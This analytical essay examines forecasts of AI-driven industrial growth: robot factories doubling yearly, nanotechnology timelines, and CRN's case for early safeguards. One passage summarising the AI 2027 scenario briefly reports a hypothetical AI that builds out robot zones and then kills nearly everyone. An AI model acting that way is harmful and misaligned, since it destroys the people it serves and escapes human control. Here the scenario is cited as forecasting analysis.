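All three numbers are questionable. Firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the first two numbers may count some of the gain twice. The authors acknowledge that some of the difference between firms comes from better equipment, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. The third number is too high for the world as a whole, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers. A steelworks that runs day and night can't make ten times as much steel, however well an AI directs its staff. A smaller gain of perhaps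 two or three times would be easier to defend.

### Stage two: factories that copy themselves in a year

In the second stage, robots and other machines can do every physical job, including making more robots. A network of factories makes the new robots, with some machines making parts for others, rather than each robot copying itself. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think a fully automated system with today's hardware could double in about a year, and the appendix to *The Industrial Explosion* reaches this estimate with two calculations.

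The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the essay has "billions", evidently a slip). If all that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). The essay then cuts this to a year or less by predicting that superhuman managers will get two to four times as much out of the same machines.

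The second asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot could work three times as many hours, and a good AI could make it twice as productive as the average worker. Its work would be worth six times as much, or $240,000.
3. A humanoid costs about $100,000, so it pays for itself in five months.

But growth on this scale would require new factories, and building them in weeks would be very expensive. These costs raise the estimate to between one and two years. The estimate then falls by half, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

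The payback method is the weaker of the two, and the paper gives it less weight. Binder uses a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock, and gets a payback time of six weeks. This calculation assumes that wages stay the same, but a hundred million robots would lower the price of the work they do. The paper also isn't quite consistent about the first doubling, which the main text puts "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years".

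Binder's own main estimate is more careful. The US government publishes tables of what each industry buys from every other, such as how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow if it reinvests all its output. Binder applied this method to 2017 data on 402 American industries, replacing the human workers with robots and computer chips. In his model, output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years after he allowed for construction delays. A tenfold rise in the cost of the robots and chips made little difference, because they are a small share of the total.

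This growth needs no new inventions. Today's economy grows slowly because building more factories is pointless without people to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An economy that can manufacture its own workers could reinvest nearly everything. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill therefore consider the case for a self-reinforcing loop stronger for industry than for software. Self-improving software needs a steady supply of new ideas, whereas a factory can copy itself using existing plans.

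The one-year figure is therefore fairly well supported, provided that robots can do every job in the network. Nobody has shown that they can.

### A worked example of the doublings

The number of robots would double faster as robots became cheaper to make. In most industries, costs fall by a steady proportion each time total production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar have no good data for robots, so they use data from other industries. Production has to double 1 to 2.5 times to halve the cost of hardware, 2 to 10 times for energy technologies, and about 3 times for the economy as a whole. For robots, they settle on a range of 1 to 5 doublings.

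Suppose the world has 1 million capable robots, the first doubling takes a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings.

| Doublings | Time for each | Years since the start | Robots at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 3.0 | 8 million |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 million |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.3 | 512 million |
| 10 to 12 | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 | 4 billion |
| 13 to 15 | 23 days | 5.8 | 33 billion |
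| 16 to 18 | 11 days | 5.9 | 262 billion |

The next doubling would take less than a week. Mathematically, the number of robots becomes infinite at exactly six years, so something must stop the process before then. Without learning, yearly doublings would give 64 million robots after six years.

The first three doublings take half the time. If the first took three years instead of one, as the appendix's "a few years" would allow, all the times in the table would triple and the whole process would last nearly 18 years.

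The learning rate matters even more. At the fast end of the range, with the growth rate doubling after every doubling, the world would reach a doubling time of one week in two years, with only 64 million robots. At the slow end, it would take about ten years and 10¹⁵ robots. That is ten times as many as the paper estimates the planet could support, assuming that each robot needs 100 watts and that robots can use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The paper's most aggressive calculation produces doubling times of less than a second, which shows how quickly this kind of extrapolation becomes unrealistic.

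### Stage three: nanotechnology at the speed of insects

Large machines eventually reach a limit on how fast they can build. Smaller ones can build faster, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and can take in material more quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a third stage, in which very small machines build a wide range of products and double in days or weeks.

These numbers come mainly from animals. Bacteria can double in hours, but the authors doubt that anything so simple could rebuild an industrial economy, so they look at the fastest-breeding animals that have brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. The learning curves suggest similar or faster speeds.

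A fruit fly is a poor model for a factory because it makes only more flies, and it eats fruit, so other organisms have already made the sugars and proteins it needs. An industrial system would have to start with rock, air and sunlight. Fruit flies show that small, complicated things can multiply quickly, much as the ribosome shows that molecular machines can exist, but they are not evidence that anyone can design a replicator that also makes engines and computers. The essay offers no such design, so the third stage is much more speculative than the second.

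### The timetables compared

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives dates for a similar sequence of events. An AI much better than any human at every cognitive task arrives in December 2027. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans everything and officials waive the usual rules. The AI directs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The robot economy could double in about a year on its own, and faster by trading with the human economy. By early 2030 it has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and later that year the AI kills nearly everyone.

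The scenario bases its one-year doubling on a comparison with a car factory, which makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is loose because a car factory doesn't make stamping presses, steel or computer chips. Binder's tables include those industries and give a similar doubling time, so one year may still be about right.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in *AI 2027* that the scenario was close to the team's single most likely path, not its average forecast. Their median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. The AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040*, describes what the team thinks governments should do. In that story, superintelligence would have come in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy still roughly doubles every year during the delay, and only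 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

The first scenario has a good record so far on software. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* credits it with predicting how quickly coding agents took over in early 2026. The scenario's factory forecasts begin in 2028, so nobody can check them yet.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects fast but less explosive change. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as predicting that AI will soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Amodei focuses on biology and medicine, and stresses that cells, animals and experiments run at their own speed however clever the scientist is. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that AI this powerful might be only one or two years away.

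Drexler, too, now writes mostly about AI and its consequences, and less about assemblers. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that a collection of AI services could automate research and development without anyone building a single all-powerful agent. His later newsletter, *AI Prospects*, describes how AI could greatly increase people's ability to design and build complex systems.

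| Source | When AI can do the thinking | What happens to physical production |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | December 2027 | A million robots a month by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | 2030, or 2040 with a deliberate delay | Roughly yearly doublings even during the delay |
| Amodei | Within a few years | A century of progress in a decade |
| Davidson and Hadshar | No date | Tenfold output, then yearly doublings, eventually days or weeks |
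| Binder | No date | Several years for the first doubling, then about one a year |

### Slow experiments

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks that slow the improvement of AI itself, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow its effect on the economy, such as factory construction and regulation. Robots and nanotechnology face the second kind even if AI no longer faces the first.

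titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, emphasises experiments. An AI can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but a good quantum-chemistry simulation can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks. The equations are too hard to solve exactly, so someone still has to check the answer in a laboratory. People there order parts, prepare samples and repair equipment, and spend much of their time finding out why the last attempt failed.

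One reply in the discussion was that a patient AI could easily wait weeks or months. Another was that AI could attempt far more theoretical work than any human team. But when experiments take up most of a project, choosing them better can save much more time than thinking faster. Suppose a project takes people ten years, with two years of thinking and eight of experiments. An AI that thinks instantly would finish in eight years. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as many, it would finish in four.

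Robots could run the experiments around the clock, but somebody would have to build an automated laboratory first. As titotal points out, the AI could not use nanotechnology to build it.

### Factories, parts and energy

Denain and Rivière (2026) examine robot supply in detail for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*. They assume that at the end of 2027 robots suddenly become useful enough to create almost unlimited demand, and that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion of production.

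The first delay is building factories. A rushed project can take six to nine months in China, while most Western countries need two years or more, though converting an old car plant takes only six to ten months. Labour is a smaller problem. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and perhaps 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

The tightest constraint is the reducer, a set of precision gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs. Manufacturers make about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if none were used for anything else. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 under strong demand.

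They conclude that makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would need unusual luck. In *AI 2027*, factories are producing robots at a rate of 12 million a year by the end of 2028. The comparison isn't exact, because the scenario includes other types of robot and puts superintelligent AI in charge. But that AI would still have to get the factories built and the gears cut within about a year.

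The historical cases also suggest a slower start. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, but the factories and workers already existed. The American synthetic rubber industry started with almost nothing and took four years to build up, even with government funding.

Binder largely agrees about the start of the transition. In his model, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity production takes about four years, because power stations are expensive and the industry is already large. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is even more cautious. He expects 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

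Energy and raw materials are less likely to stop the process. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little damage at first. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would double in about two years instead of one. Davidson and Hadshar note that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes. That record is only partly reassuring, because the world economy has doubled about every twenty years, which gave people decades to find each substitute. If it doubled every year, they would have a few months.

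A few jobs may also resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. But those workers would have to learn the remaining task quickly, which would be harder if it were, say, repairing the machines that make advanced chips.

### Missing data about touch

Sceptics of humanoid robots say that robots lack touch data and that nobody has a quick way to collect it. Binder replies that control, not hardware, has been holding robots back. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable. If a person can do skilled work with such crude tools, a sufficiently intelligent AI should be able to as well.

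This is a good answer to anyone who thinks robots need a perfect hand. It answers the point about data less well, because the amputee has spent a lifetime learning how objects behave, and the cable passes some of the force back to their shoulder.

Binder also argues that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot, since jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. That may be true, but AGI defined this way is harder to build because it must have those skills. An AI could solve open problems in mathematics and write most of the world's software without them. Moravec's paradox is a reason to expect AI to acquire them later. If so, the industrial explosion would begin some years after AI had overtaken people at most desk work.

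### Can intelligence alone produce nanomachines?

Robots already exist, so AI would only have to improve them. A nanofactory would need inventions that may not be feasible, so titotal's objections are more serious for nanotechnology than for robotics.

The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle, began in the early 2000s and planned to sell working nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all its members were theorists. Moriarty's team was the only experimental group to join, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. The main obstacle was that diamond surfaces are extremely hard to image at the scale of atoms, so the experimenters could not tell whether a reaction had worked. This problem had not come up in years of calculations about tools. titotal concluded that such problems are almost impossible to foresee without deep practical experience, and guessed that molecular nanotechnology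 was at least 60 years away at the 2023 rate of research, if it was possible at all.

Events since then support both sides. titotal wrote that the field was "fairly dead" and that placing one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. By May 2026, the team at CBN Nano Technologies was routinely placing pairs on silicon. But the team succeeded by turning the microscope around, after years in the laboratory, and nothing in that history suggests that a brilliant theorist could have skipped the experiments.

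*Grey goo is unlikely* makes a different objection, similar to Smalley's. To make one atom bond where you want it, a large group of other atoms has to hold and activate both parts, and a structure that does this is "something very much like an enzyme". The 2026 experiments weaken this claim because their tools are small, rigid molecules that look nothing like enzymes, though they have worked for only a few reactions.

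Several readers told titotal that the argument does not address Yudkowsky's claim, which is about what a superintelligence could do. The essay considers only the next decade or so and assumes no intelligence explosion. Other readers said that a superintelligence would not need diamond machines because it could engineer ordinary bacteria.

That led to an argument about evidence. One reader compared Yudkowsky to someone who says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, then, when an expert explains that the boilers are sound, says it will hit a sandbar instead. The ship might still sink, but listeners should be a little less confident that it will. Another reader replied that the real prediction was sabotage and the boilers were only an example. The first reader has the stronger argument, since people usually pick their strongest example, so its failure is some evidence against the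 prediction. The reply doesn't help anyone forecasting nanotechnology itself, because an AI that can manage without nanotechnology gives us no reason to expect nanotechnology soon.

### Putting a probability on nanotechnology

The most explicit recent estimate comes from *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022). Ben Snodin, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is even possible in principle at between 20% and 70%. He defined it as nanoscale machinery that can make a wide range of high-performance products at a cost of no more than about $1,000 per kilogram, and can produce its own weight in three days or less.

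He then estimated the chance that it arrives by 2040, in two parts. Without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, he guessed 1–2%. With it, he multiplied three guesses:

- a 16% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2040;
- a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible;
- a 40% chance that, given both, the technology follows before 2040.

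The product is about 3%, which brings the total to 4–5%. Snodin called the numbers "very made up". Assuming the technology is feasible, he put the median date at around 2110. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who guessed in 2013 that something similar would take 100 to 300 years.

The first of the three guesses, 16%, now looks low. Raising it to 50% increases the product to 10%, and even certainty about transformative AI increases it only to 20%, because feasibility and the time needed still limit it. If transformative AI arrived early, around 2030, there would be ten years for the work, which would justify more than 40% for the last step. Snodin's method would then give a nanofactory by 2040 a probability of perhaps 25–30%, which is much higher than his original figure but still below even odds.

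The 2026 carbon experiments justify raising the odds a little further. Snodin thought building with scanning probe microscopes was not the most promising approach, but he said surprisingly fast progress on it was perhaps the most likely way for his forecast to be wrong. He expected years of visible development before anything like a nanofactory appeared.

Forecasting sites focus more on robots than on nanotechnology. Epoch AI and Metaculus opened a set of robotics questions alongside Denain and Rivière's report in April 2026. Robot output is a better subject for this kind of forecast because forecasters can check their predictions against the number of robots produced each year.

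### When would the clock start?

All these estimates depend on when AI becomes capable enough, and well-informed people still disagreed about that at the end of 2026. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. By November, in his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

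Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, was less impressed. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. His forecasts have also become shorter, however. An earlier interview with Patel opened with his view that AGI was three decades away, and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his estimate as 30 to 35 years or more, compared with 10 to 15 for his colleague Matthew Barnett.

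Patel and Erdil may disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. Patel's 2030 date is for expert-level thinking, while Erdil's forecast is for full automation, which presumably includes physical work that nearly everyone expects to come later. They also draw different lessons from recent progress. Patel treats mathematics as a preview of other fields. In the earlier podcast, Erdil argued for a long wait because acting competently in the world may be much harder than any specialised kind of reasoning.

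If Patel is right, and robots can do physical work as soon as AI can do the thinking, Binder's model implies that physical output would first double in the mid-2030s. Erdil's median would put the doubling in the mid-2040s. Neither date is a forecast of when anyone will build a nanofactory, because Binder's calculation assumes only the machines and production methods American industry used in 2017.

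## Why would a technology decades away call for action now?

A technology decades away can warrant action now if the safeguards against it would take just as long to build. CRN made this case for molecular manufacturing repeatedly between 2003 and 2008. The logic is sound, but whether it justifies a particular action depends on how burdensome that action is. A cheap study can be worth starting even if early arrival is unlikely, while worldwide restrictions need much better evidence.

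### The argument in four steps

CRN's argument has four premises:

1. Molecular manufacturing may arrive within the next ten or twenty years.
2. Without safeguards, it would do severe harm.
3. Once somebody builds the first nanofactory, the world will change too fast for governments to improvise.
4. Effective safeguards take years to build.

If all four are true, people should start on the safeguards before they know whether the technology is coming. The argument fails if any of them is false. If change were gradual, for example, governments could write rules as problems appeared, as they did for cars. If safeguards took only a few months, people could wait for the first assembler before starting on them.

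Treder (2005), in *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams*, compared the situation to driving fast at night towards a chasm, with headlights that don't reach far enough for the driver to stop. He called for high beams, meaning thirty studies that CRN had outlined and wanted to begin at once, and for a bridge over the chasm, meaning worldwide restrictions on the use of nanofactories. He thought braking might not be enough, because other countries were in the same "drag race in the dark". The comparison assumes that the chasm is there, but in 2005 nobody knew whether a nanofactory could work, let alone whether one would exist within ten years.

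The fourth premise has the best support. In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), Treder said of such a body, "We don't need it today", but thought creating it might take as long as twenty years. History suggests this was a reasonable guess. Governments opened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb. They can act much faster when they already have the legal powers. The United States put export controls on an AI model within days of its release in 2026, presumably because the system of export controls already existed.

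CRN based the third premise on Phoenix's nanofactory design. In the Foresight Institute's *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, Treder predicted that each tabletop factory "could make ten thousand more pretty quickly". Treder and Phoenix later wrote in *Small Machines, Big Choices* that how long such a spread would take was a major variable in assessing the risks.

But warning signs may appear in the years before the first nanofactory. Suppose safeguards take ten years to build and clear signs appear six years before the technology does. A government that starts when it sees the signs will be four years late, while one that waits for the technology will be ten years late. The carbon experiments of 2026 could be an early sign, but they followed years of unpublished work, so outsiders can't rely on getting the full warning.

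In 2008 Treder reviewed CRN's six founding statements. Five of them, such as the claims that unwise use would be very dangerous and that nobody could prevent the technology, could be true of a technology due in 2200. Only the sixth, that nanofactories might arrive within a decade, made the others urgent. Without it, he wrote, they might be "only of academic interest", at least for a long time. He thought CRN had apparently won the argument about feasibility, but he saw "a huge difference" between the technology arriving someday and arriving soon. He also conceded that it was "arguably unachievable" to have policies in place before the technology was complete.

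### The harms CRN feared

KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) reports that CRN had identified eleven significant risks. Three of its main worries were:

- **An arms race.** A country with nanofactories could design and mass-produce new weapons so quickly that its rivals could not tell who was ahead. Open Philanthropy adds that this would take only a very small manufacturing base, which would presumably be hard for inspectors to find.
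- **A monopoly.** In Writings by Ray Kurzweil's *Revolution in a Box*, an interview, CRN wanted to stop any single nation, bloc or multinational company from controlling the technology. Treder thought a government could use it to make enough networked cameras to watch everyone, for about a million dollars.
- **Economic disruption.** People who can make goods at home stop importing them. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* uses the example of China, which then relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign investment. If foreigners stopped buying its manufactured goods, the turmoil could become violent.

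CRN also listed grey goo, but that fear soon became less prominent. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (Drexler and Phoenix, 2004) argued that accidental grey goo was not the main danger. Machines that don't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient for manufacturing, so engineers would have no good reason to build machines that do. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that the fear had distracted people from serious issues such as strategic competition between countries. Someone could still build a runaway replicator as a weapon, but rules against careless engineering would do little to prevent that.

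Restrictions have dangers of their own. Treder warned that small nanofactories would be easy to smuggle, so harsh limits might create a black market, and governments might respond with constant surveillance. The second premise, that an unprepared world would suffer badly, may be true, but it is harder to use as a reason to prepare early because bad preparation might also cause serious harm.

The technology could also do a great deal of good. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, tried to add up its effects on wealth, the environment, war, surveillance, AI and space travel. They expected it to worsen violence by rogue groups and increase the dangers of AI. But they thought the environmental benefits might be the largest effect, because cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air could largely solve climate change. They tentatively concluded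 that the net effect would be good. If so, any safeguard that delays the technology also delays its benefits, and an argument based only on the harms leaves out that loss.

### Will the technology arrive before the safeguards?

CRN described the likelihood of each date in words, so any calculation requires converting them to percentages. For illustration, suppose "might" by 2010 means a 10% chance, "likely" by 2015 means 60%, and "almost certainly" by 2020 means 95%. Suppose also that the chance was zero in 2003 and rises in a straight line between these dates.

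If safeguards take ten years and work starts in 2003, they are ready in 2013. Even if everyone had started at once, then, the technology would have had about a 40% chance of arriving first: 10% by 2010, plus three-fifths of the 50 percentage points between 2010 and 2015.

By early 2008 CRN had pushed its dates back by about five years, so the same percentages then applied to 2015, 2020 and 2025. If work starts in 2008, the safeguards are ready in 2018, and the chance that the technology comes first is again 40%. If the dates were pushed back another five years in 2013, the chance would also be 40% for work starting then. As long as the forecast slips by a year every year, the case for starting now remains equally urgent.

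CRN's public statements had the same quality. In early 2007, scientists at a British government workshop spent a week designing three research projects related to atom-by-atom manufacturing. In ScienceBlog's *British Breakthrough Highlights Nanotech Policy Gap*, Treder responded that "our time to prepare is getting shorter". About a year later he reported the five-year delay, but CRN did not conclude there was more time to prepare. IEET's *Underrating the Mid-Range*, which Treder wrote in October 2008, emphasizes the period from five to twenty years ahead, which moves forward every year.

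A renewed warning may be justified. If governments had built the safeguards between 2003 and 2013, they would not have needed to start again in 2018. People kept making the argument partly because nobody had acted on it. But early work can go out of date, and each failed forecast is a reason to trust the next one less.

The 40% figure is the chance that preparation would be too late even if it started now. To see how much starting now would help, we have to compare it with starting later. The table uses CRN's original dates and gives the chance that the technology arrives before the safeguards are ready.

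| Time needed to build safeguards | Start in 2003 | Start in 2008 | Reduction in risk from starting in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7% | 40% | 33 points |
| 10 years | 40% | 81% | 41 points |
| 15 years | 81% | Over 95% | At least 14 points |
| 20 years | Over 95% | Over 95% | A few points at most |

The last row is a problem for CRN's argument. If a global administration took twenty years to create, it would have been ready in 2023, but CRN thought the technology would almost certainly exist by 2020. On those estimates, starting at once would hardly have helped. It would have been better to look for safeguards that took five or ten years, even if they were less complete.

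Whether to start preparing now depends mostly on the chance that the technology arrives early, and surprisingly little on the median forecast date. In 2003, one hypothetical forecaster gives the technology a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 but is very unsure, and gives it 20% by 2013 and 30% by 2018. Another expects it around 2030 and is fairly confident, with only 1% by 2013 and 3% by 2018. If preparation takes ten years, the first forecaster has much more reason to start at once, even though the first forecaster's median date is twenty years later. Waiting five years raises the chance that the technology arrives before preparations are finished by 10 percentage points for the first forecaster and 2 for the second.

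Uncertainty about when a technology will arrive can strengthen the case for preparing. Anyone who agrees with Phoenix that no sensible timeline for an assembler is possible should spread the probability of its arrival over many decades, including some early dates.

Cost decides the rest. Starting now is worthwhile if

added protection × damage the safeguards would prevent > added cost of starting now.

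In 2022, Ben Snodin estimated a 4–5% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040. Spread evenly over those 18 years, that is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, so waiting five years adds a little over 1 percentage point of risk. If safeguards would prevent $1 trillion of damage (also an illustrative figure), starting now rather than in five years is worth about $12 billion. Thirty studies at $1 million each would cost far less than that. A worldwide system of licences and inspections might cost more, especially if it also delayed cheap solar power.

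Umbrello and Baum argue that an unlikely event can deserve attention if its consequences are large enough. Multiplying probability by harm supports this, but the method needs a limit. If someone describes the harm as the end of humanity, almost any probability will justify almost any expense, and the same is true of dozens of other imagined catastrophes. People choosing among them still need to know which are more likely and which they can do something about.

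### Rules made too early

CRN wanted to act before the technology became hard to control, but people who act that early know very little about what they are controlling. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people can see the harm a technology does, it is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that control is hard at this later stage because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it resist control.

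Cars are a good example. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. Nobody was in a position to regulate exhaust fumes or suburban sprawl, and by the time those problems were obvious, whole cities depended on cars.

Early rules on molecular nanotechnology could have gone wrong. A government that wrote laws in 1990 based on *Engines of Creation* would have focused on free-floating assemblers that copy themselves. By 2004 Drexler himself was recommending a different design. The most advanced experiments of 2026 use a large microscope and single-use molecular tools, which such a law would probably not have mentioned.

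This is a strong objection to detailed early rules but a much weaker one to early research, since research is meant to reduce ignorance. Umbrello and Baum concede that early analysis is more ambiguous, but they think any information available at that stage is especially valuable because people can still use it. Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. A government could do this by training a few specialists, or by passing a law that expires after five years unless legislators renew it. A permanent treaty based on one expected design would be much riskier.

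### Nordmann's "if and then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007), the philosopher who disputed that technology as a whole is accelerating, objected to the starting point of the whole discussion. He attacked arguments in which the first half of a sentence introduces a possible technology and the second half treats its consequences as a problem for today. His examples came mostly from debates about enhancing human bodies, but one was about molecular manufacturing: *if* people could achieve it within 20 to 50 years, *then* we need to prepare for global abundance and a new kind of economy. In a footnote, he called this one of CRN's main tenets.

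"If nanofactories come, we will need new institutions" doesn't imply "we need new institutions". Anyone who argues from the first to the second has to show that nanofactories are likely enough, and close enough, to justify starting work now. Nordmann thought writers usually skipped this step, either by assuming that engineers could build anything the laws of nature allow or by extending an exponential curve until it reached the technology they had in mind.

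CRN supplied the missing step by giving dates and an estimate of how long safeguards would take, so in that respect Nordmann's criticism is unfair to its argument. The criticism fits CRN's rhetoric better. In *A Time to Prepare*, Treder began with "Assuming the theory works" and went on to call the technology apparently inevitable. By the end, he had dropped the assumption and wrote that people without a wise policy "will walk blindly off a cliff".

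Nordmann contrasted this with global warming. Politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real and then asked what might stop it, without debating the ethics of living under water. The contrast is most useful for dangers that grow steadily enough to measure. CRN's third premise was that nanofactories would spread very suddenly, in which case there might be no comparable trend to observe until it was too late.

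Nordmann also objected to writers who shifted the burden of proof. His main example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption" that could well turn out to be false. Nordmann compared this kind of reasoning to creationism. Bostrom's claim looks cautious twenty years later, now that AI is proving famous theorems.

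Another of his examples has aged similarly. According to the minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients with brain implants could spell at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and about 40 a few years later, and might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann considered this a misuse of Moore's law. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation, so the workshop's forecast was too optimistic by years rather than centuries.

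CRN's dates, meanwhile, all passed without a nanofactory. Ignoring all speculative technologies would therefore have been right about CRN's forecast but wrong about AI, while taking them all seriously would have meant accepting CRN's forecast too. Each forecast seems to need separate examination. Nordmann and Rip (2009) came close to this view in *Mind the gap revisited*. They observed that nobody had much incentive to check predictions about nanotechnology or hold people to their claims, and they called for more discussion of the quality of promises.

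### Attention taken from present problems

Nordmann's other main complaint was practical. He called ethical concern "a scarce resource" that people should not squander on incredible futures, since time spent on nanofactories can't be spent on anything else.

Nordmann and Rip noted that in 2003 three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Six years later the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, but much of this work was about things like machines that could read people's thoughts. Ethicists had mostly overlooked the fact that deep-brain stimulation, which was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease, could also alter their moods and even their personalities. They had also paid little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors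 and hospitals. Nordmann and Rip added that worries about the most futuristic ideas could reflect badly on ordinary research.

CRN's priorities do fit the complaint. Treder compared the usual worry, that tiny particles in existing products might be poisonous, to driving with the low beams on. But those products were already on sale, and people could be breathing in the particles.

It is harder to show that speculation caused the neglect. A philosopher who enjoys thinking about mind-reading machines would not necessarily have studied remote monitoring otherwise. CRN was a very small organisation, and governments spent vastly more on ordinary nanotechnology than anyone spent on preparing for nanofactories. The objection is strongest where speculative work and work on current problems compete for the same people and money, as on a committee's agenda or in a fixed research budget. It supports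 keeping speculative work modest but is a poor reason to do none.

The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that writers make clear how much they know, but he would call it explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics. People could then think through a world with nanofactories without presenting the result as advice on near-term legislation.

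### The cost of false alarms

Warnings that don't come true can make people ignore later ones. Drexler made a partly similar complaint when he wrote that fear of grey goo, or runaway machines, had hampered rational public debate about nanotechnology, though his own book had introduced many readers to the idea.

The damage is partly deserved, because a failed forecast is a reason to trust the forecaster less. Suppose that in 2003 a listener thought CRN's forecast and a sceptic's were equally likely to be right. In the illustrative numbers, CRN's forecast gave a 5% chance that no nanofactory would exist by 2020, and suppose the sceptic's gave 98%. When 2020 passed without one, the listener should have given CRN's view of the technology only about a 5% chance of being right, and the sceptic's 95%. The calculation could still justify some preparation, but it should now use a much smaller chance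 of early arrival than CRN kept forecasting.

Advocates can reply that a warning may be justified even if the disaster never happens. Someone who correctly sees a 10% chance of disaster will appear to have raised a false alarm nine times out of ten, and people don't regret buying fire insurance because their house didn't burn down. This is a good defence of anyone who gave a probability of 10%, but not of CRN, which said "almost certainly".

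Stating forecasts as percentages would make early warnings easier to forgive, and so would agreeing in advance on the signs that should lead to more expensive measures. A government might pay for a few specialists now and begin negotiating a treaty only after, say, two independent laboratories had built a molecular tool that could reload itself. This approach costs little if the technology never comes, but it fails if the decisive work happens in secret.

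### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

Since about 2020, the argument for urgency has shifted from nanofactories to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. Their argument has the same structure as CRN's, but its first premise is better supported. The key date is when AI can do the work of capable researchers, and AI has made rapid, measurable progress towards that.

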